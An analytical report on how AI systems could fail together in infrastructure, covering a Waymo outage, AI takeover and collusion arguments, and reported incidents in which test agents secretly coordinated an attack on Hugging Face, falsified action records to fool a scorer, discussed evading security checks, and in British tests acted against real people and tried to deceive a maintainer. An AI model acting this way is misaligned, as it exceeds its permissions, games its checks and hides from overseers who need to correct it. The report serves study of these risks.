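A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, and Waymo's AI-driven robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the company's cars added to the congestion. Waymo designed them to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Occasionally a car sends a request for confirmation before it crosses, and these requests go to human support teams, according to the trade publication IoT Insider. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut produced so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed and some cars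 had to wait for an answer.

The timing of the requests mattered, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten people who each take half a minute per request can answer 1,200 an hour. If 500 cars each send one request, spread over an hour, hardly any have to wait. If all 500 send their requests in the same minute, the last car waits about 25 minutes, possibly in a traffic lane.

Each car took a reasonable precaution, but many cars took it at once, and that caused the trouble. This was correlated behaviour within a short cascade from the power cut to the signals to the cars. Learned models drove the cars, but the backlog came from a confirmation rule that Waymo had introduced early on and had not yet adapted to a larger fleet. Human approval, usually considered a safeguard, was the bottleneck in this case.

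Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals. That may well be right, but it also suits the company, whose account omits how many cars stalled and how long they waited. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

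Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that hundreds of police and fire crews directed traffic by hand in the meantime, and that the robotaxis were carrying passengers again by Sunday evening. Waymo is now giving all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Because the cars share software, the company can correct the whole fleet at once, but a change that leaves them not cautious enough would also affect every car.

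### A fictional cascade through cloud, grid and cars

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* opens with a much larger, fictional disaster, a "Great Agentic Cascade" in July 2028 that causes days of chaos and hundreds of deaths. The essay was published in November 2025 on Schneier on Security, the website of the American security specialist Bruce Schneier.

One scenario begins with a minor bug at a company that manages traffic for many of the biggest internet services. AI agents at the affected services start renting servers from other cloud companies. Agents at those companies interpret the rush as a possible cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Firms that have their own servers switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of driverless cars connected to the cloud pull over,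 and ambulances and fire engines get stuck behind them. At the same time, small investors' trading agents cause turmoil in the stock markets.

Every agent does what its owner wants. The agents have no joint aim, although the essay describes them as inadvertently colluding. In this report's terms, the story is a cascade with correlated behaviour at several points.

The opening bug is entirely plausible, since the essay models it on real internet outages in October and November 2025. Firms could plausibly rent servers automatically too, but moving to a rival cloud company is harder than getting more capacity from the same one. A firm must have its data and software ready at the rival in advance, so fewer firms would manage the move than the story needs.

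The cloud companies could react this way without AI. A sudden surge in requests can look like an attack, and a company that recognised the requests as genuine might still have to ration its servers. But its staff would soon hear that a competitor was down, and could override the agents if they had kept the ability to.

The link from computing to blackouts is the weakest. When a firm moves work from a cloud company to its own building, much of the electricity demand moves with it. Total demand might rise somewhat, because idle servers still use power, but grid operators keep reserves for sudden changes. A blackout would probably require a grid that was already strained, or a large shift onto one weak part of it. The utilities would also have to let AI agents cut off customers without approval, which goes well beyond the load-shedding advice that ERCOT lists as a possible future use.

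San Francisco lends some support to the last link, because robotaxis there made traffic worse during a power cut. But they stalled at dark signals, whereas the fictional cars stop during a cloud failure, and it isn't clear that a well-designed car would need the cloud to keep driving. There would also have to be millions of these cars by July 2028, far more than operate today. The fictional cars also pull over, which is what Waymo directed its cars to do to keep out of the way of emergency vehicles. To block an ambulance, they would have to stop in the traffic lanes, as some of the real ones did.

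As a forecast, the story is improbable. Even if each of its five links had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 3 per cent chance of happening. Schneier on Security presents the story as fiction, accepts that experts could dispute the details, and says the broader point is how unpredictable agents will be. This defence is partly fair, because a cascade could take many other routes. But the details still matter. For instance, if utilities don't let agents cut off customers, this route ends before anyone loses power.

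### Are these just ordinary engineering failures?

A sceptical engineer could reply that none of this needs a special theory about AI. The failures of 2003 and 2024 happened without AI, and their remedies were familiar, such as trimming trees, testing alarms and releasing updates in stages. Anyone who has run a call centre would recognise the backlog in San Francisco. Reliability engineers have studied common-cause failures for half a century, and an operator who worries about exotic AI failures may neglect routine maintenance that would prevent more harm.

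The main answer to this objection is that AI may make such failures larger and harder to recover from, because it acts fast, is difficult to understand and comes from a few suppliers.

AI's speed would add less to the danger of a power grid collapse than it first appears. The final collapse in 2003 took seven minutes, and the Task Force considers a cascade impossible for people to stop once it has started. AI would make more difference where people currently slow things down, such as when a manager has to approve the rental of a thousand servers or an operator has to order a blackout. Those delays give somebody a chance to notice that other systems are in trouble. The relays in Ohio and Michigan show how much can be lost when equipment acts before anyone has that chance.

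A more serious difference is that AI systems are opaque. CrowdStrike could trace its crash to one missing piece of information, and it wrote a patch for one of its internal tools the same day. Engineers usually can't find a single faulty line in a learned model. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation of its own decision need not be true. They add that some risks arise only when products from different companies interact, so these risks may not appear until the system is in use. But systems without AI can be opaque too. The Task Force warned that it might never be possible to fully prove its account of the fastest part of the 2003 cascade.

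Shared models may be the most important cause of joint failures, though evidence is still scarce. The problem predates AI: in July 2024, a failure at one supplier disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. A crashed computer is easy to notice, but a flawed model could keep running and give many organisations the same bad recommendation, which might look reasonable in each control room. An operator who checked with a neighbour using the same model would see the same recommendation and could miss the error.

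Recovery could be easier than in 2024 if the supplier runs the model on its own servers, because it can return every customer to an earlier version at once, without sending technicians to each computer. This works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same flaw and the network is still up. Otherwise, people have to run the equipment by hand, as the police and fire crews did at San Francisco's junctions. Recovery could then be harder than in 2024, because staff who have relied on AI for years may be out of practice.

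The engineer is right about the mechanisms and most of the remedies. None of the three real cases involved an AI failure that spread from one industry to another. The possible size of such a failure depends heavily on β, and estimating β would require knowing which operators rely on which models.

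## The argument that AI systems could coordinate against people, premise by premise

When crews restored power in 2003 and repaired crashed computers in 2024, nothing was working against them. Some AI safety researchers think that future failures could be different, because AI systems might have reasons to act together and to stop people from undoing the result. Applied to infrastructure, their argument has six premises:

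1. Operators hand real authority over infrastructure to capable AI systems.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned.
3. Acting together serves the misaligned systems' aims.
4. They can coordinate without anyone catching them in time.
5. Safety interlocks, manual operation and fragmented ownership do not contain the result.
6. People cannot regain control soon enough to prevent serious harm.

Anyone who rejects one premise can reject the argument, although people could still come to harm in other ways. The premises also don't specify how much harm would occur or by when. Disrupting one city for an evening would be far easier than cutting off a country's power for a month.

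### Where the argument comes from

Several of the premises appear in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected many AI systems across the economy to go wrong, and doubted that catastrophe would come from a single malicious one that surprised its creators. Training keeps whatever performs well, he reasoned, and a system that seeks influence will perform well in order to gain it. Such systems would make themselves useful for years, while people came to depend on automation so heavily that they "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". From then on, the systems would have more to gain from seizing influence than from behaving well.

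Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail in response to the shock and make it worse. More systems then face conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail too. The systems don't need to communicate, because each responds to the same change in its situation. This is closer to correlated behaviour than to collusion, although the systems have aims that conflict with people's.

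Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or AI system is the main cause. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind their competitors. The automated companies, including some utilities, trade with one another in a "production web" that eventually runs without people. Competition keeps the process going no matter which company takes each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person rejoins them.

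Correcting or shutting down one AI system would achieve little, because another would take over its role. In Critch's stories, this happens because of competition rather than a shared goal, though it would look like evidence of collusion.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumed that AI systems were hostile to people and asked whether they would win. He imagined that around 2036 a company trains a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He assumed that training takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run some 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age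 population. These inputs are very uncertain, but Karnofsky's point is that AI systems could be dangerous through numbers alone, even if they were no cleverer than people.

The UK government's 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* brought these ideas into official planning. It distinguishes between people gradually handing over decisions and AI systems actively seeking influence, and notes that the first would make the second easier. To reduce human control, an AI system would need both the disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. An accompanying annex lists the ability to cooperate with other highly capable AI systems among the capabilities that could raise the risk.

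The discussion paper calls the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* described such a scenario as highly unlikely with the technology of the time, and cited the linguist Emily Bender's objection that such warnings distract from more pressing harms. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, nevertheless listed autonomous AI systems that evade human control as a potential future risk, according to the House of Lords Library. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

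### Why infrastructure is usually leverage or a side effect

None of these authors describes an AI system whose goal is to jam roads or cut off power. An AI system would gain little from a blackout itself, but it might gain a lot from controlling who has electricity. The UK government lists critical infrastructure, money and computing resources among the things an AI system with strong hacking abilities could gain access to. All three would help an AI system pursue almost any goal.

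Control of infrastructure is useful to an AI system mainly because it makes people hesitate to shut the system down. If switching off an AI controller would also cut the supply to a hospital, the operator has a reason to wait. Karnofsky imagines AI systems using threats to make political leaders or company heads cooperate. Threats may not be necessary, though. In Critch's stories, the automated companies' facilities become so "intertwined with our basic needs" that people cannot stop them.

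Critch also provides the clearest case of harm as a side effect. In his scenario, farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out because the machines do not need them and nothing in their objectives protects them. He does not list electricity, which his automated companies run on, among these resources.

A nationwide blackout is a popular scenario for an attack by AI systems, but it looks more like an accident. AI models run in data centres that use a lot of electricity, so a general blackout would shut down the systems that caused it once the backup generators ran out of fuel. Competent systems would have more reason to keep the grid running and control who gets the power, or to cut off one district briefly while their own computers ran somewhere else.

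### Premise 1: operators hand over authority

The systems with the most authority over infrastructure today are mostly not the most capable ones. SCATS retimes whole networks of traffic signals, but it follows fixed rules and cannot plan. General-purpose agents can plan, but grid operators that use language models have them read and advise. A sceptic can say that the argument fails at the first step, because the people in charge of dangerous equipment are cautious and can keep refusing to give control of it to systems that can plan.

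The usual reply is that people can make this decision gradually. The UK government observes that organisations already hand decisions to flawed algorithms because these are cheaper than people or work at least as well. As production comes to depend on AI, restoring human control costs more. In Critch's stories, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano writes that people may also automate the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it. An operator could then hand authority to AI systems without anyone on its staff knowing exactly how much.

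Competition is much stronger in some kinds of infrastructure than in others. Robotaxi companies compete for passengers, and Waymo has already given its software control of steering and brakes. A water company usually has no rival that could win its customers by automating faster, and it has a lot to lose from unsafe water. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for vehicles and least plausible for water treatment. The grid is somewhere in between, and capable AI may first gain authority there by managing customers' energy use, where grid operators have the least say.

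### Premise 2: some of the systems are misaligned

The argument depends on a strong kind of misalignment, in which a system has an aim that goes beyond its assigned task and that human control would obstruct. Almost any software that optimises a target is misaligned to a much lesser degree. For example, a signal program may leave two cars waiting on a side street, but it has no use for allies or secrecy because nothing in its inputs or outputs represents the people who could switch it off.

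Christiano's reason to expect that training would produce influence-seeking systems was that many different goals would lead a capable system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is a single narrow target. His reason to doubt it was that training changes a system gradually, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its performance. He said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he found it very plausible that they would appear by default.

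Tests may not settle the question, because if developers give more authority to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. A critic can fairly object that good behaviour then counts as evidence for both sides. Researchers can still partly test the claim by looking for systems that behave differently when they have no sign that anyone is watching. According to the UK government, laboratories had already seen many cases of AI systems pursuing unintended goals by 2023, but an unintended goal in an experiment is very different from a lasting hostile aim in a control room.

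### Premise 3: acting together serves their aims

Two misaligned systems may have conflicting goals. If one pursues cheap electricity and another pursues fast deliveries, each may need resources that the other is using. Neither has an obvious reason to help the other succeed rather than the people it works for. Karnofsky doesn't address this objection because he assumes that the AI systems are willing to coordinate.

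Systems with unrelated goals may still share a narrow interest, such as not being switched off. Suppose a system gets a value of 1 from behaving well, 5 from a successful joint attempt to escape human control, and 0 from a failed attempt (these numbers are invented). Joining is worthwhile if the attempt has more than a 1 in 5 chance of success. That chance depends on how many others join, so systems that hold back when they expect to act alone may all join once they expect the others to. Karnofsky likens this to a revolution, in which people avoid doomed attacks on their own and wait for an opportunity to act together.

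In the same example, people could weaken premise 3 by raising the value of good behaviour from 1 to 2. The attempt would then need more than a 40 per cent chance of success to be worth joining. People could also reward a system for reporting the others. With an even chance of success, joining is worth 2.5 on average, so a system that expected a reward of 3 for exposing the plan would do better to expose it. This works only if the systems weigh their options this way and believe that people will keep their promises.

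### Premise 4: they can coordinate without anyone catching them in time

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued against this premise in the most detail. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that engineers can readily prevent collusion even among AI systems far more intelligent than people. In his view, collusion is difficult when there are many participants with different histories and conflicting objectives, and when a single defector can ruin the plan. It is even harder when they can communicate only through limited channels, make one-off decisions that others cannot observe, and know little about one another's circumstances.

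Drexler adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to create these conditions. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, and competing critics catch more mistakes. Any one of them might also expose a deception.

The effect of numbers is easy to calculate. Suppose that each participant has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others. The probability that a plan with n participants stays hidden is then:

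P(hidden) = 0.9ⁿ

For ten participants this is 0.35, and for fifty it is 0.005, or 1 in 200. The chance of exposure also grows over time. If each of ten participants has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan in any given week, the probability that it stays hidden for a year is 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.005.

This calculation assumes that participants choose independently, which may not be true of copies of one AI model. If fifty copies always make the same choice, they count as a single participant, and the plan stays hidden with probability 0.9. The table shows some cases between full independence and identical choices.

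| How the participants decide | Ten participants: probability of staying hidden | Fifty participants: probability of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 20% chance that all choose alike, otherwise independently | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Copies of five independent models, with each model's copies choosing alike | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Copies of one model, all choosing alike | 0.90 | 0.90 |

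With fifty participants, even a 20 per cent chance that they all choose alike makes secrecy about 36 times more likely than if each chose independently. The number of different models can therefore matter far more than the number of systems. Real copies would fall between always choosing alike and choosing independently, because they have different instructions, data and roles.

Using copies of one model also weakens oversight. In *Scaling sameness*, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that when agents built on the same model fail together, the failure can look like genuine agreement.

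Drexler's remedy is to make the systems different on purpose. In an online discussion of his proposal, he wrote that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". That works for an organisation that designs its whole set of AI systems, but nobody does this for a city, so the owners of separate systems may use the same model without knowing it.

Only some of Drexler's other conditions hold in infrastructure. The systems have many owners, and most of each owner's equipment has no direct channel to anyone else's. But the systems operate side by side every day, and each can observe some of what the others do through traffic, prices or grid frequency. Partial collusion may also be enough to cause harm. If a few systems can black out a district, the others' refusal makes no difference unless one of them warns somebody.

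Another reply to Drexler is that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain, whatever arrangements people made. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires "something like a theorem", and his critics have not produced one. His case is strong as advice to designers but weaker as a forecast, because it depends on somebody following the advice. It also has less force against the kind of coordination Christiano described. If each system simply responds to the same opportunity, there may be no messages to intercept and no shared plan for a defector to reveal.

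### Premise 5: the existing barriers do not contain the result

An engineer could accept the first four premises and still expect the plan to fail because of how the infrastructure is built and run. A conflict monitor does not run on AI, and commands from the controlling software have no effect on it. Staff can switch equipment to manual, and thousands of separate owners would all have to lose control of their equipment for a whole country to be affected.

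These barriers could still share causes of failure, a problem Dung and Mai (2025) raise about combining AI safety techniques. The conflict monitor and the AI system have almost nothing in common, so they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Manual operation is less independent because staff who rely on AI get out of practice, so the trend that makes premise 1 true also weakens one of the barriers in premise 5. If AI systems acted during a heatwave or a cyberattack, as Christiano's account suggests they might, crews and reserves would already be stretched.

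Fragmented ownership is the most important barrier to large-scale harm. Karnofsky considers a similar objection, that many companies and governments with their own AI would balance one another. He answers that this doesn't help if the AI systems are willing to coordinate across owners, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of people. This is reasonable, but it leaves out owners who have no capable AI to join in, such as a rural water company that runs its pumps on fixed rules.

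Premise 5 is therefore easy to satisfy for some kinds of harm and hard for others. No interlock prevents badly timed but lawful signals from delaying an ambulance. Cutting off water and power to a whole country for weeks would require defeating many unrelated barriers, some as simple as a hand-operated valve.

### Premise 6: people cannot regain control soon enough

Karnofsky is not very reassured by the obvious objection that people could shut the AI systems down. He agrees that it would be harder for them because they need servers and electricity and have no bodies with which to guard either. But they could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or make it appear that a company's computers were still doing their normal work. They could also spread over many sites, so that shutting down one would achieve little.

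A second reply is that people might be able to shut the systems down but could not tolerate the consequences. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to billions of AI workers, they have no other way to get it done. The AI workers could also stop them from reversing the change. In one of Critch's stories, governments cannot close the automated companies without fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

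Both replies assume a world far more automated than it is in 2026. Karnofsky assumes enormous numbers of AI systems as capable as people, and Christiano assumes an economy that runs mostly on AI labour. Neither shows that a city today would be unable to regain control of its traffic signals. The more relevant problem for the near future is that removing an AI controller may leave nothing to run the equipment, unless the operator has kept a simpler system and staff who can use it.

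People might also stop the process early, before they lose control. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but notes that revolutions can break out quickly once people see a chance of success. Christiano argues that if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for stronger protection.

The time available to prevent harm depends on the service. A patient in an ambulance may have minutes, while a hospital with its own generator may have days. People could therefore die in an incident that engineers fully reverse by the next morning. Such an incident would satisfy premise 6 as worded here, but it would fall well short of loss of control, which would take much stronger evidence to establish.

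### One controller instead of many conspirators

A single-controller takeover calls for different precautions from collusion. TakeoverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, part of a website about AI takeover scenarios, treats collusion among deployed AI systems in different roles as a separate scenario. A single controller needs no agreement between systems with different aims, so the argument does not need premise 3, and there is no independent partner who might expose the plan. But the controller does need very wide access.

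The same arithmetic applies to access as to secrecy. Suppose a controller has a 10 per cent chance of gaining command of the equipment at each of three organisations. If the three chances are independent, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining command of all three. If one shared supplier gives access to all of them, the chance is 1 in 10. Using different suppliers therefore protects against both collusion and takeover.

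People might also give the controller its access. One route to catastrophe in the UK government's annex begins with a company that gets so far ahead of its competitors that its model controls several key systems, or is the basis for the models that do. Karnofsky describes a route for a world where people have deliberately kept the number of AI systems small. A single system gets into enough servers to copy itself, then earns money and recruits people to rent more servers.

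*The polarity problem*, a draft essay on whether one AI system or several would end up dominant, points out that a system with enough power would probably stop others from gaining as much. Other AI systems would then have a reason to resist it, and perhaps to warn people about it. If the systems collude, such help is less likely, because those best able to warn people may be part of the plan.

### How the premises combine

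Because the argument needs all six premises, its probability is a product:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

If each of the six factors is 0.5, the result is 1.6 per cent, and if each is 0.9, it is 53 per cent. Two people who differ only moderately on each premise can therefore differ by a factor of more than 30 on the conclusion. Strong doubt about one premise also has a large effect. With five factors at 0.9 and one at 0.05, the result is about 3 per cent.

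Each factor has to be the probability of a premise given that all the earlier premises are true. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the barriers fail and, considered separately, a 20 per cent chance that people cannot regain control in time. Multiplying these gives 4 per cent. But if the barriers have failed, crews are probably overstretched and the systems involved are probably capable. The chance that people cannot regain control might then be 70 per cent, which makes the product 14 per cent.

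Conditioning can also lower an estimate. If operators have handed authority to AI, they may have done so because the systems had been reliable for years, which would make serious misalignment less likely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he divided the argument into six claims and estimated a 5 per cent probability of catastrophe by 2070. The newsletter calls this figure a lower bound because a catastrophe could also happen in other ways. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a forum post that works through his six claims, likewise makes each probability conditional on all the earlier ones. Carlsmith's claims concern a much larger catastrophe than the failure of a city's infrastructure, so his figure does not apply to the six premises here.

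Critics say that dividing an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look less likely than it is, because people tend to avoid probabilities close to 1 and many cautious estimates multiply to a very small number. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted this concern but answered that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true at once. He added a version of the argument with fewer premises as a check.

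In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected to this framing and argued that the question should be how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Multiplying the probabilities then lowers the estimate of safety instead of the estimate of catastrophe. If safety depends on six things going right and each has a 90 per cent chance, the probability of safety is only 53 per cent. Lifland's framing is better if the world is dangerous unless several things go right. Infrastructure in 2026 seems closer to being safe unless several things go wrong, since most operators have not yet handed over the authority that premise 1 describes.

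Other routes to the same harm raise its total probability, but by less than it might seem, because they share some of the premises. Suppose premises 1, 2, 5 and 6 each have a probability of 50 per cent, which gives all four together a probability of 6.3 per cent. Collusion also needs premises 3 and 4, which at 50 per cent each have a joint probability of 25 per cent. A takeover needs wide access instead, which might have a probability of 20 per cent. If wide access is independent of premises 3 and 4, the chance that at least one of the two requirements is met is 1 − (0.75 × 0.8), or 40 per cent. The total probability of harm is then 2.5 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for collusion alone.

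The total cannot exceed 6.3 per cent, however many such routes there are, as long as they all depend on the same four premises. Only a route that avoids at least one of these premises can raise the total above that. Two examples are an unplanned cascade, which can happen without any misaligned system, and an attack in which people direct the AI.

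## What experiments and incidents show about AI agents acting together

The evidence on AI agents acting together comes from software tests that went wrong and from simulated workplaces and markets. None of it involves AI systems that ran infrastructure and used it to harm the public. It is therefore relevant mostly to premises 2 to 4, which concern misaligned aims, shared interests and secrecy. It is much less useful for judging whether operators will hand over authority (premise 1) or whether physical barriers will hold (premise 5).

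### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its new models could break into software, using 898 tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. An agent passes a task by exploiting one specified flaw in a program and returning a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Over five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

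These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

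The agents were apparently trying to learn how OpenAI scored them. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. The agents soon found the hidden strings by other means, but they had read about the benchmark online and expected a second check on how they got the strings. Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find clues about it. METR used AI software to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents.

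OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. The agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had, and OpenAI reports that the effort did not improve their scores.

The cooperation was more elaborate than any previously documented among agents that were supposed to work alone. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Agents reserved shared resources, asked others to wait and vetoed one another's plans. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn from the attempt. The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

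Coordination between the agents also often went badly. Agents overwrote one another's files, and one announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

This evidence supports premise 3, that acting together can serve misaligned systems' aims, but the conditions favoured cooperation. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and they were all trying to beat the same scoring program. An agent that schedules power-line repairs and one that retimes traffic signals would have much less in common.

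The support for premise 2 is more limited. The agents pursued a passing score in ways their instructions forbade, and some began seeking access and information for the group that had no clear use in their own tasks. This is collusion by the definition given earlier, because they shared an aim that went against the interests of the company they worked for. But METR did not report that any of them aimed to hurt people or permanently escape human control. One agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines because of the ethical risk, although it continued with the rest of the attack.

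### Why no agent warned anyone

Drexler argued that a plan with many participants is fragile because a single defector can expose it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Many of them recorded that the attack was outside their task. METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so.

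If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting somebody, the probability that none would do so would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. Either the chance was far below 1 per cent or the agents did not choose independently, and both are likely with so many copies of one model. Of the few agents that considered alerting somebody, some treated reporting as somebody else's job, and others saw no easy way to reach a person. An operator could change both of these reasons. It could easily give agents a place to report to, though the incident cannot show whether they would use it.

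OpenAI quotes some agents that read the messages, judged the attack unethical and declined to take part. One agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. In another case, an agent hesitated over an unauthorised action until a fellow agent sent the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It then proceeded as though someone in charge had approved the action. This last case would worry a utility most, because it means that one agent can push another into an action it was right to hesitate over.

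On premise 4, the agents went unnoticed without being especially secretive. Their messages and recorded reasoning were readable, but nobody was monitoring these tests. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small trials in which agents falsified the record of their actions. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, although agents also discussed how to avoid automated security checks.

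The first such message dates from 12 May, during an earlier training run, and an OpenAI team noticed the messaging later that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the messages, without realising what the messages meant. By 8 July, agents in new runs had set up a replacement message board. The new agents had the same tendency as the earlier ones, and it produced the same result. They were not defending the old board, which had already gone, so the replacement does not show the kind of adaptation that separates collusion from a shared fault.

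Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Most had already stopped by then, because a large share of the runs ended simultaneously early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Other agents later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, and OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July. People did regain control, but too late to stop the attack at its height, and doing so delayed research considerably. The incident modestly supports premise 6 as worded, but it fell well short of a loss of control.

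METR's account has important limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public details. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the most important question for infrastructure safety.

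### Rogue agents or a careless test

In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He believes that OpenAI had rewarded them for communicating and that the test environment's security was extremely lax.

OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company trains some agents to divide up a task and talk to one another, and it believes the unauthorised messages grew out of that training. It also found that one training run had reinforced prying into hidden files and test systems. Still, the training was meant to teach agents to cooperate on the same task through an approved tool, and these agents cooperated on different tasks through an unapproved channel. Training can itself produce misalignment, so Misra has explained where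 the misalignment came from without showing that there was none.

On his reading, the danger in infrastructure would come from what operators reward. Suppose two neighbouring utilities each score an AI agent on how quickly it closes reports of power cuts. Both agents might learn to close reports while homes are still without power, and if they could see each other's work, one might learn to do this from the other. Neither would need to be hostile to anyone, and the remedy would be to change the score.

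Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports his view, reporting that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

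The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. When the company later repeated such tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That claim deserves some caution because the company improved its monitor with hindsight.

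If Guerrero-Saade is right that negligence was the cause, the incident gives less reason to worry about how AI models behave and more reason to worry about whether operators are competent. A careful utility could then avoid a similar incident with measures that already exist. But negligence can still do serious harm, as it did in the 2003 blackout, which began with negligence over trees and an alarm. Small water companies also lack the specialists in this problem that OpenAI employs, and Gulf News notes that hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to fix their software and build defences.

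CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". These views conflict less than they seem to, because either a well-guarded test or better-aligned agents would have prevented the incident. The two sides would disagree more clearly about agents that attacked an outside company while the ordinary safeguards were switched on, but there is no such case here.

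### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

About two weeks later, something similar happened on a smaller scale at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a piece of protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

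Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) went out of bounds, compared with 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3 per cent) and none of the remaining 44. These percentages could easily have been different, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, but that person refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

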